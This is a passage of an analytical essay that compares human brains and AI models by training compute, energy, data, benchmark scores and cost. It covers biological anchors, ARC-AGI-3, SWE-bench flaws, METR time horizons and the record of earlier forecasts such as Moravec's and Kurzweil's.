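**The genome anchor** keeps the long examples but reduces the model to 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched for short genomes that could grow into large brains, which is easier than searching all possible brains. But genome size is a poor guide to ability. Alexander mentions a Japanese plant whose genome is fifty times larger than ours. Cotra was also sceptical, because by the same reasoning a model that learned new games as well as a mouse-sized brain should have cost only about $2 million to train, and nobody had built one.

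**The evolution anchor** adds up the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm, performing 10^4 FLOP/s. With 10^21 such animals alive at any time, for 10^16 seconds, the sum is

10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP

At that rate, Grok 4's training run equals 50 seconds of evolution.

All six figures assume 2020 methods, so a later training run must be converted to its 2020 equivalent before it is compared with them. Grok 4's training used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a twentieth of the adjusted lifetime figure. But if the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls by a factor of 243 over five years, and the same run would have needed about 10^29 FLOP in 2020. That is about ten times the lifetime figure and a hundredth of the short-horizon one. The conversion is rough,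 and Kosoy's doubts about conversion rates between old and new algorithms apply to it too.

### Lifetime or evolution?

Byrnes defends the lifetime total in *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*. He compares the genome to the code researchers write for a learning program, and a person's experience to the training run. For the sake of argument, he assumes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very unlike today's neural networks, and that researchers will eventually discover and understand it. If so, we can't use the large data requirements of existing networks to estimate what the new algorithm would need. The fact that nobody has yet trained such an AI with a lifetime's worth of computation isn't evidence against the lifetime anchor either, because nobody has the algorithm.

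Byrnes also rejects the factor of 1,000. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a computer would need to match the brain, so a further penalty for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice. He expects the true factor to be below 1 once programmers have improved the software. For example, a circuit of 30 neurons might send a wave of activity around a loop. A programmer could produce the same rhythm with one line of code that calculates a sine wave.

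Byrnes thinks that, under his assumptions, there is more than about a 25% chance that training could cost less than $10 million. One H100 running at its peak 16-bit speed would need about 278,000 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP. At $2 an hour, that costs about $560,000, or $1.4 million if the chip averages 40% of its peak. Many companies could afford this today, so the obstacle is the missing algorithm. A commenter objected that the conclusion depends mostly on his assumptions, and Byrnes agreed that he had argued only for what follows from them.

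The case for including evolution is that it shaped newborns' brains to expect certain kinds of input, so *Biological Anchors* treats everything our ancestors experienced as part of our training data. One reply is that the genome is too small to carry much training. It holds 750 megabytes, less than 1/78,000 of the low-end estimate of 59 terabytes for the brain's synapses, so it can't specify each synapse's strength.

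But a short message can take a lot of computation to find. A thief who tries every combination of a ten-digit safe code may need ten billion attempts. Similarly, the genome's size limits how much evolution could pass on, not how much computation went into finding it.

Counting "some of each" is less of a compromise than it sounds. If developers have to repeat a fraction f of evolution's computation, the total is

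10^24 + f × 10^41

The two terms are equal when f is 10^-17. If developers had to repeat a billionth of a billionth of evolution's computation, that would add a tenth of a lifetime's computation. If they had to repeat a billionth, it would add 10^32 FLOP, or a hundred million lifetimes' worth. The total therefore depends mainly on whether researchers can find by thinking what evolution found by trial and error, and we can't learn that from any estimate of the brain's speed.

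Even the evolution total may be too low to serve as an upper bound, because it counts the animals' nervous systems but not the world they lived in. A developer who wanted to repeat evolution would have to simulate some kind of world. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra* points out that this would take far more computation than storing text or running an Atari game. On the other hand, Cotra notes that evolution was wasteful. The number of animals depended on how many the environment could feed, not on how many the search needed, and which ones survived often depended on luck.

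To compare how efficiently people and models learn, it is better to match one training run with one human lifetime than with all of evolution. Both totals then leave out the work that produced the learner's starting point, which is a genome and a culture for a child and an architecture and a library of human writing for a model. If the human total includes evolution, the machine's total should also include the research, failed experiments and human writing that made the training run possible. Forecasting the first human-level AI is different, because researchers still have to find whatever the genome supplies.

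### Copies share the cost

A developer can copy a trained model without repeating the training, while every person has to learn from scratch. Training Grok 4 took as much computation as 500 human lifetimes, so if 500 copies each did one person's work, the training per copy would match a human's. The site of 40,000 Rubin GPUs could run 160,000 copies at 10^15 FLOP/s each. Dividing the training among them gives 3 × 10^21 FLOP per copy, or 1/320 of a lifetime.

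People work for decades, though, and developers often replace a model within a year or two. A career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, so 500 careers are 40 million hours. If the 160,000 copies worked around the clock, they would reach that total in 250 hours, less than 11 days. This assumes the copies can do the work and that there is enough of it. The copies would also share the same knowledge and blind spots, unlike 160,000 people with different experience.

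It is less clear whether copies can pool what they learn afterwards. Byrnes imagines ten copies of an eight-year-old's brain that spend an hour on different activities, such as reading about trucks or building a sandcastle, and asks whether an engineer could combine everything they learned into one brain. Developers routinely do something similar with neural networks, which learn from many examples at once. A commenter argued that animals are no evidence against it, since they couldn't split and merge even if their learning algorithms allowed it. Byrnes agreed that parallel learning would help but thought that some learning has to happen in order, such as multiplication before advanced algebra. Parallel learning shortens training time but doesn't necessarily reduce the total computation.

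For rare abilities, counting one lifetime can also understate the human compute. Go schools train thousands of children for each one who becomes world champion. If it takes 10,000 students to find a champion (an invented number), their combined lifetime compute is 10^28 FLOP, or 20 times Grok 4's training compute. But the students who fail still learn to read, cook and recognise their friends, so counting all of that compute toward the champion's Go overstates the human total.

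### Energy spent on learning

Over 25 years, a brain at 20 watts uses about 4.4 megawatt-hours (MWh), and a whole body at 100 watts uses about 22 MWh. Olin-Ammentorp uses the body's figure because the whole body may help gather the information a person learns from. By the review's estimate, those 25 years take as much energy as training a 10-billion-parameter model, and the largest training runs use thousands of MWh.

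A model's size doesn't determine its training energy, because the amount of data matters equally. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so 200 billion tokens require

6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^11 = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

The table assumes H100s that average 40% of their 16-bit peak and draw 1,500 watts each, including cooling and the rest of the server.

| | Energy |
|---|---|
| Brain, 25 years | 4.4 MWh |
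| Whole body, 25 years | 22 MWh |
| Body and food supply, 25 years | 330 MWh |
| 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 12.5 MWh |
| 10 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 625 MWh |
| A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 520,000 MWh |

Olin-Ammentorp's comparison is therefore about right for a 10-billion-parameter model trained on a few hundred billion tokens. If the developer used 10 trillion tokens, training would take as much energy as 28 people use in 25 years. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take as much energy as 24,000 people use in that time. Divided among 160,000 copies of the model, that energy would be 3.3 MWh per copy, which is less than one brain uses in 25 years.

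Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly made a version of this comparison at an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, quotes him as saying, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." He mentioned 20 years of life and the food eaten in that time, then added the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He thought the fair comparison was between the energy a person and a trained model each use to answer a question, and that AI had "probably" already caught up.

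Raising a human for 20 years at 100 watts takes 17.5 MWh, which is a lot by household standards but only 1/30,000 of the energy used in the largest run in the table. If 100 billion ancestors lived for an average of 30 years at 100 watts, they used 2.6 × 10^12 MWh, about 85 years of the world's current electricity generation. But that energy helped to produce everyone alive today, and divided among 8 billion people, it is about 330 MWh each. AI models learned from the writing of many of the same ancestors, so some of that energy counts toward their total too.

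*Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized the remark. As an answer to concerns about electricity demand, the remark has the same weakness as the comparison of writers' carbon emissions. Parents will feed their children whether or not OpenAI trains another model, so the training energy adds to the energy people already use.

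### Words and other data

Children learn to speak from far fewer words than language models are trained on. Suppose a child hears two hours of speech a day at 200 words a minute. That is 24,000 words a day and 175 million by the age of 20, or about 230 million tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, 1,300 times as many. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion, about 65,000 times as many. At six hours of speech a day, the ratios would still be about 430 and 22,000.

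Cotra put GPT-3's data at about 100 lifetimes. Her figure is lower because she compared the text with what a person would read in 32 years without stopping. By a similar calculation, DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

Counting all the senses reverses the comparison. Cannell estimates that the optic nerves deliver about 10^7 bits a second, or 10^16 bits over 10^9 seconds. At his figure of 10 bits per token, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens contain 1.5 × 10^14 bits, about a seventieth as many. But most visual input repeats what the eyes delivered a moment earlier. People who are blind from birth also learn language and reasoning without it, so visual input can't explain how people learn from so few words.

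The extra text also teaches a model more than how to speak, since it covers dozens of languages and more subjects than anyone could study. The ratio of words therefore overstates how much better children are at learning the same thing, though breadth alone can't easily explain a thousandfold or larger gap. Evolution may have prepared the brain for language, or the brain may have a better learning algorithm. Word counts can't distinguish between these explanations, which lead to different choices between the lifetime and evolution totals.

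### Does training compute rank animals and machines?

In 2022, Cannell proposed that lifetime compute and training compute belong on one scale. Performance, he argued, is roughly proportional to

P = C × T

where C is the operations in each step and T is the number of steps. He made a list of 17 systems, eight of them brains or parts of brains and nine of them artificial networks, and sorted them by P. The table shows some of them. The last column recalculates his animal figures with one spike per synapse per second instead of the 100 he used for most animals.

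| System | His figure for P | With 1 spike per second |
|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10^17 | 10^15 |
| AlexNet (image recognition, 2012) | 5 × 10^17 | unchanged |
| Lizard | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 | unchanged |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^19 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^20 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | unchanged |
| Human | 10^25 | 2 × 10^23 |

Cannell never measured ability. He suggested that a committee of experts could rank the systems, but relied on his own view that the order was mostly obvious. He described each system in a few words, such as "Ambush, Play, Curiosity" for the cat. His graph shows training compute by year, with levels marked for a worm, a bee, a raven and a human. It has no axis for ability, so it can't show that ability rises with compute.

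If all the animals are assumed to have the same firing rate, the choice of rate affects how they rank against machines but not against each other. At one spike per second, humans fall below GPT-3 and ravens fall below AlphaGo. Cannell accepts an average near 1 Hz for humans but counts each synaptic operation as worth about a hundred operations in an ordinary network, because the brain skips so much unnecessary work. That factor may be right, but the position of every animal relative to every machine depends on it.

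Comparing ravens with apes is a harder test. Cannell's list has no great apes, but his method gives the orangutan a score of 9 × 10^23, about 45 times the raven's, assuming 30 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and about ten years to maturity. Yet young ravens did about as well as orangutans on several kinds of task. Counting neurons gave a gap of only 15 times. Including learning time widens it because ravens mature sooner, so the scores match the animals' performance even less well.

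The long-finned pilot whale is another difficulty. Cannell says it has about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as a human and matures about 50% faster. Even if that halves its learning time, the whale scores slightly higher than a person. He explains that there is less to learn in the open sea and few chances to use tools. This is reasonable, but it adds a factor that isn't in the formula. The newer work on minke whales suggests that the pilot whale's neuron count may also be wrong.

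Cannell also lists the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They performed the equivalent of 5 × 10^28 operations, far more than any brain on the list, but learned nothing. His claim doesn't cover these computers because he limits it to flexible and efficient learning systems. But if any system that does badly can be called inefficient afterward, no failure could count against the claim. A fair test would choose the systems in advance, include unsuccessful ones, and have judges score them on shared tasks without knowing how much compute each system used.

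Progress in algorithms contradicts strict proportionality. If algorithms improve threefold each year, two models built five years apart can perform equally well even though their values of P differ by a factor of 243. Cannell's list spans 14 orders of magnitude, so an error of that size would still leave a worm below a cat and a cat below a human, but it could change the order of a cat and a raven, or of GPT-3 and a human.

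## Compare performance on the same tasks

Cannell's list had no shared tasks, so nobody could check whether his ranking matched ability. Giving people and machines the same tasks makes that check possible, without a theory of how brains compute. Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed spans a factor of 10,000, but that uncertainty doesn't affect this comparison because it doesn't use the brain's speed.

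The drawback is that a score measures how well a system performs now, but not what it needs in order to improve. In March 2026 the best AI system scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. By September the best score in the standard test setup was 62.7%. Nobody could have predicted from the March score whether that rise would take six months or ten years.

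Researchers can also disagree about why a system fails. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims in its full title that perception, not planning, governs results on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the benchmark, concludes that perceiving the screen does not limit the best models. A low score is consistent with both explanations, but they suggest different remedies.

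Progress on one test is also a poor guide to progress on another. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone watching speech-recognition scores in 2013 could not have known that reading-comprehension scores would rise sharply after 2016. By 2018 language models had beaten people on one reading test but were still useless for most tasks.

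### Building a matched comparison

The choice of tasks can decide the result of a comparison in advance. The ARC Prize Foundation tested each candidate game on ten members of the public and considered it only if at least two finished it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people finished each one. Six or more finished many of the games, but a typical person might still fail some. The selection rule also removes any game that only a machine could solve.

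The human baseline can be an average person, an expert or the best performer. Suppose ten people try a game. Five give up, and the others finish in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 moves. A model that takes 40 moves matches the median finisher but needs twice as many moves as the best player. Because five people gave up, the median finisher came third out of ten, so matching that player is better than matching the average person. Members of the public are a sensible baseline for a question about general adaptability. An employer who wants to know whether a model can replace a specialist needs to test specialists.

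Time limits and pay affect how hard people try. ARC Prize paid its players $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. It asked them to stop after 20 minutes on a game and cut them off at 30. Some players rushed through the games looking for easy ones, and the researchers excluded their sessions. The models had no comparable time limit, but the test stopped them on any level where they used five times the human number of moves.

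Access to tools also affects the comparison. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment in which the model could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it built separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. The human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of a model and its tools.

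### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. For each level a model completes, the score compares its number of actions with that of the median person who completed the level:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)², up to 115%

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The paper's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%, but its text gives a maximum of 115%, and so does the official scorer, according to *VISTA* (2026).

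Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A model that matches people on the first four levels and fails the fifth gets 10/15, or 67%, while one that finishes all five with twice the human number of actions gets only 25%. The score is therefore not the share of games a model solves.

We can still estimate how little the models of March 2026 achieved. Because the test stops a model at five times the human count, every completed level earns at least 4% of its value. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it completed levels worth at most an eighth of the total.

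The metric measures how much experience a player needs to learn a new game, which is a reasonable comparison between people and machines. It counts only actions that change the game, so a model can evaluate a million possible moves before choosing one without affecting its score. The metric doesn't include time, energy or computation.

### Two scores on the same day

In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows a model each screen and passes its moves to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories to fit the model's working memory.

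| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the harness explains the gap. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning turned off than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the games it solved in both setups, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

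OpenAI had already found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score rose when the harness retained its reasoning and condensed its history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, so Astra's score was 8 times Sol's. Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored on a different harness, which is almost 13 times as high.

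The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it gives them all the same interface. There is a good case for using the adapter to compare a model with a person, since a human player remembers why she made her last move and doesn't have to rely only on her notes.

ARC Prize originally ruled out harnesses on its official leaderboard because the intelligence of a harness's designer can raise the score. In an example from its paper, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. This objection is weaker against the Provider Adapter, whose features are not specific to these games.

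In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not claim that this makes Astra a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much human work lacks.

### When the test itself is faulty

A benchmark can also mismeasure ability because its answers have leaked or its scoring rejects correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of programming ability, had both flaws. It contains 500 tasks from open-source software projects. In each task, the model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and it passes if the changed code passes hidden tests.

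OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and the review found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one task described a single fault, but its tests covered three.

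Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could pass them honestly, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so most of the gap between their score and 100% was due to the test.

But some models passed such problems, which suggests that they had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one, its written reasoning included the fact that a required parameter had appeared in version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. Each could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts, and Gemini could do so given only a task's identification number.

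Leaked answers raise scores and faulty tests lower them, and the two errors may not cancel out. A human baseline wouldn't fix this, because the person would face the same faulty tests without having read the answers. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

### Measuring tasks by human time

Benchmarks also become too easy, and a score on an old one can't be compared with a score on its successor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to solve this by measuring all tasks on the same scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

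METR timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks that took from a second to many hours. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. If p is that chance, t the human time and h the 50% horizon, the curve is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × log2(h ÷ t)

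The slope, β, measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 for the original tasks, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. If β is below 0.25 for most models, METR considers the link between human time and success too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful.

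With a slope of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the curve gives these task lengths:

| Success rate required | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 76 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

A user who can accept a 50% failure rate can give this model tasks that take a person two working days (16 hours). The limit drops to five-minute tasks if the user can accept only a 1% failure rate, assuming the curve still holds that far from its midpoint. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and the model itself may finish a 16-hour task in minutes.

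METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists both 50% and 80% horizons. METR called values above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it used in the first half of 2026. That set contained few tasks that long, and a model that passes nearly every task has too few failures to estimate the task length at which it would fail half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

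Changing the tasks also changes the estimates, even when the models stay the same. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

METR released a new version, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November 2026. It added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports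 that Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. Those figures come from another news outlet, so they are weaker evidence than METR's own tables.

### What human time leaves out

Human time captures how much work a task contains. A task with more steps usually takes a person longer and gives a model more chances to go wrong, which is why the curve fits at all. But some work, such as multiplying long numbers, is slow for people and easy for machines. By contrast, people recognise a friend's face in under a second, but engineers needed decades to build machines that could. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises METR's tasks but calls its whole approach flawed because it uses human time to measure difficulty.

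Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to test the assumption that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale of human time. He estimated the relationship from the data instead of assuming its shape. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, but followed a nearly straight line outside that range. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

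The human times are uncertain. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

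Other errors make the horizons look longer than they are. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%. The people METR timed were also new to the code, and someone who works on it every day might be up to ten times faster.

A more basic objection is that the tasks are unlike real jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to limits that METR itself acknowledges: a computer must be able to score every answer, no task involves working with others, and few tasks penalise a single mistake. He also criticises the human times for coming from a small, unrepresentative group of people.

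Records of real work support this objection. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents in October completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. But a model with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should complete 81% of three-hour tasks and 70% of six-hour ones. Fitting METR's curve to the October figures gives a 50% horizon of only about 2.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 17 minutes.

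Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives nearly the same 80% horizon for OpenAI, 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests. For Google it gives about 9 minutes. It concludes that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. They certainly do for this kind of work, but the human times at OpenAI are estimates, and a single horizon doesn't show how much success varied, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to run models.

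### Results per watt

A score alone doesn't show how much power a system used to achieve it. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, divide a model's accuracy by the power it uses. They tested small models that run on personal devices and found that this ratio rose about fivefold between 2023 and 2025.

Accuracy per watt is useful for choosing between systems of similar accuracy, but it undervalues the last few correct answers. If one model gets 90% of questions right at 100 watts and another gets 99% right at 200 watts, the second makes a tenth as many mistakes, but its accuracy per watt is 45% lower. A device that guesses at random on a four-choice test gets 25% right using almost no power, so it would have a higher accuracy per watt than either model.

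Power also doesn't include how long a task takes. If two models are equally accurate and draw the same power, they have the same accuracy per watt, even if one needs an hour for an answer and the other needs a second. Energy per solved task, counting failed attempts, avoids both problems.

### The price of one solved game

The dollar cost per solved task includes hardware and labour as well as energy. For repeated attempts, the cost per solved task is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate, plus any payment for success. ARC Prize's figures allow a direct comparison for one game.

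The set on which Astra scored 99.9% has 55 games. The run cost $18,817, or $342 per game. Even one unfinished game would have lowered the score by more than 0.1 points, so Astra must have finished them all. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt, and another $5 for each game they solved. If half of all attempts succeed (an assumed figure), each solved game costs

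$12.78 ÷ 0.5 + $5 = $30.56

which makes the model 11 times as expensive.

ARC Prize suggests that the brain's energy would be a closer comparison than the fee. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, powering a 20-watt brain for 90 minutes costs 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents per game, and the model costs about 500,000 times as much. But OpenAI's price covers chips, buildings and profit as well as electricity, so this compares the model's full price with only the brain's energy cost, and the fee is a better comparison for a buyer.

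The ratio also depends on how certain the buyer needs to be that someone will solve the game. The table assumes that the buyer has to hire everyone in advance and that each person independently has a 50% chance of solving it. Each person then costs $15.28 on average, including the bonus.

| Chance of success required | People needed | Human cost | Model's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | $15 | $342 | 22 |
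| 90% | 4 | $61 | $342 | 5.6 |
| 99% | 7 | $107 | $342 | 3.2 |

The model becomes cheaper relative to people as the required success rate rises, because it seldom fails. The bottom row is the least certain, since finishing all 55 games doesn't rule out a true failure rate of about 5%. People's chances of success also aren't independent, because some games are harder than others. For a game that only two people in ten can solve, 99% certainty that at least one person solves it would take 21 people and cost $289, close to the price of the model.

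The ratio moves the other way when the person is more reliable. Take a three-hour research task on which an agent succeeds 46% of the time. If a researcher always completes it for $300, and each attempt by the agent costs $20 to run and $50 to check (all three prices are invented), one attempt costs $70, less than a quarter of the researcher's price. Reaching a 90% chance of success takes four attempts, which cost $280. Reaching 99% takes eight attempts, which cost $560, nearly twice the researcher's price. In practice, an agent that fails once may keep failing for the same reason, and then no number of attempts would be enough.

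Any such ratio soon goes out of date. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. At that rate, the $342 game would cost between $34 and $68 a year later, much closer to the human price of $30.56.

Users don't necessarily spend less when the price of a fixed result falls, because they can buy more results or attempt harder tasks. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI agents reached $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. We therefore can't tell from spending per user whether a given task has become cheaper. Finding out requires repeating the task to the same standard and recording the full cost.

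## Check the quantity against past forecasts

Since the 1970s, forecasters have used figures for the brain to predict when human-level AI will arrive, so some of their predictions are old enough to check. A quantity that had predicted the timing well would deserve some trust, even without a theory of why it works. The table gives the three best-known forecasts.

| Forecast | Quantity | Figure based on biology | Date implied | Outcome by late 2026 |
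|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Operations per second | 10^13 | Before 2010 for a supercomputer, by 2030 for a computer costing $1,000 | Hardware arrived on time |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Operations per second for $1,000 | 2 × 10^16 | 2023 | Hardware far too expensive |
| Cotra, 2020 | Training compute | 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP | 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052, almost 80% by 2100 | Undecided |

### What Moravec predicted

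Moravec changed his forecast several times, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). In 1974 he put the brain at about 10^12 operations per second by comparing its switching with a computer's. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers and reach that speed in about ten years. Nobody made the effort, and by the end of the 1970s he was allowing 20 years. For his 1988 book *Mind Children* he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. For *Robot*, a decade later, he scaled by volume and got 10^14. His 1974 chart showed the cost of a transistor falling 100-fold every decade, so the hundredfold rise in his figure for the brain would alone delay the forecast by ten years.

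People disagree about what the 1988 book predicted. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* portrays Moravec as promising strong AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second, and the forecast failed on that reading. Paul Christiano found no evidence that Moravec expected human-level AI in 2010. He thinks the book makes no very precise predictions and generally refers to the years from 2030 to 2040. Gwern Branwen reads it as a hardware forecast that cheap machines would match the brain's speed by the 2030s.

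The book supports the later dates. It forecasts that a $10 million supercomputer will reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer will do so by 2030. The section is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. Moravec explained in 2004 why he didn't use the supercomputer date. By the mid-1980s he thought AI researchers were unlikely to get a supercomputer, since their own machines had been stuck at a million operations per second for decades.

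But Moravec forecast when human-level AI would arrive, as well as the hardware for it. He opens a chapter he published online, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), by claiming that growth in computing power sets the pace for the arrival of intelligent machines. In *Rise of the Robots*, from 1999, he expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. His dates for human-level AI therefore run from 2028 to 2040. None has passed, although Yudkowsky uses Moravec's forecast as his main historical example of a failed biological forecast.

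The hardware arrived on schedule or early. In 2004, Moravec was already describing several supercomputers faster than 10^13 operations per second, a speed Yudkowsky says they reached in 2008. One was a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that cost about $6 million. As for cheap machines, an H100 performs 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, so 10^13 takes a hundredth of the chip, a share that would cost $1,000 even if the whole chip cost $100,000. At 64 bits, it would take nearly a third of the chip. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the prediction "remarkably accurate".

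Other parts of the forecast were less accurate. *Rise of the Robots* predicted that by 2010 there would be person-sized robots with roughly the abilities of a lizard, able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Shops sold robot vacuum cleaners by then, but no robot that did all those chores.

Moravec also expected a different kind of program. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) reports that he told New York magazine in 2026 that his 1988 forecast was more or less on course. According to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克* (2026), a Chinese article on the interview, he admitted that he had imagined programmers writing a separate module for each ability. He hadn't expected neural networks to acquire abilities from data.

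That mistake matters for the choice of quantity. Most AI programs of the 1980s had no long training phase, so it seemed that a computer only had to be fast enough to run a mind. Today's developers also need enough computation to train it. A machine at Moravec's 10^13 operations per second would take about 95 trillion years to perform the 3 × 10^34 operations of Cotra's medium-horizon estimate. Computers matched his figure for the brain more than 20 years ago, and human-level AI has not appeared. His record is decent evidence that growth in computing drives AI, but it gives almost no support for treating 10^13 operations per second as a threshold.

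### Kurzweil's thousand-dollar brain

Yudkowsky's dialogue also cites a 2001 forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil calculated that matching human intelligence takes 2 × 10^16 operations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's 1988 figure, and that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023.

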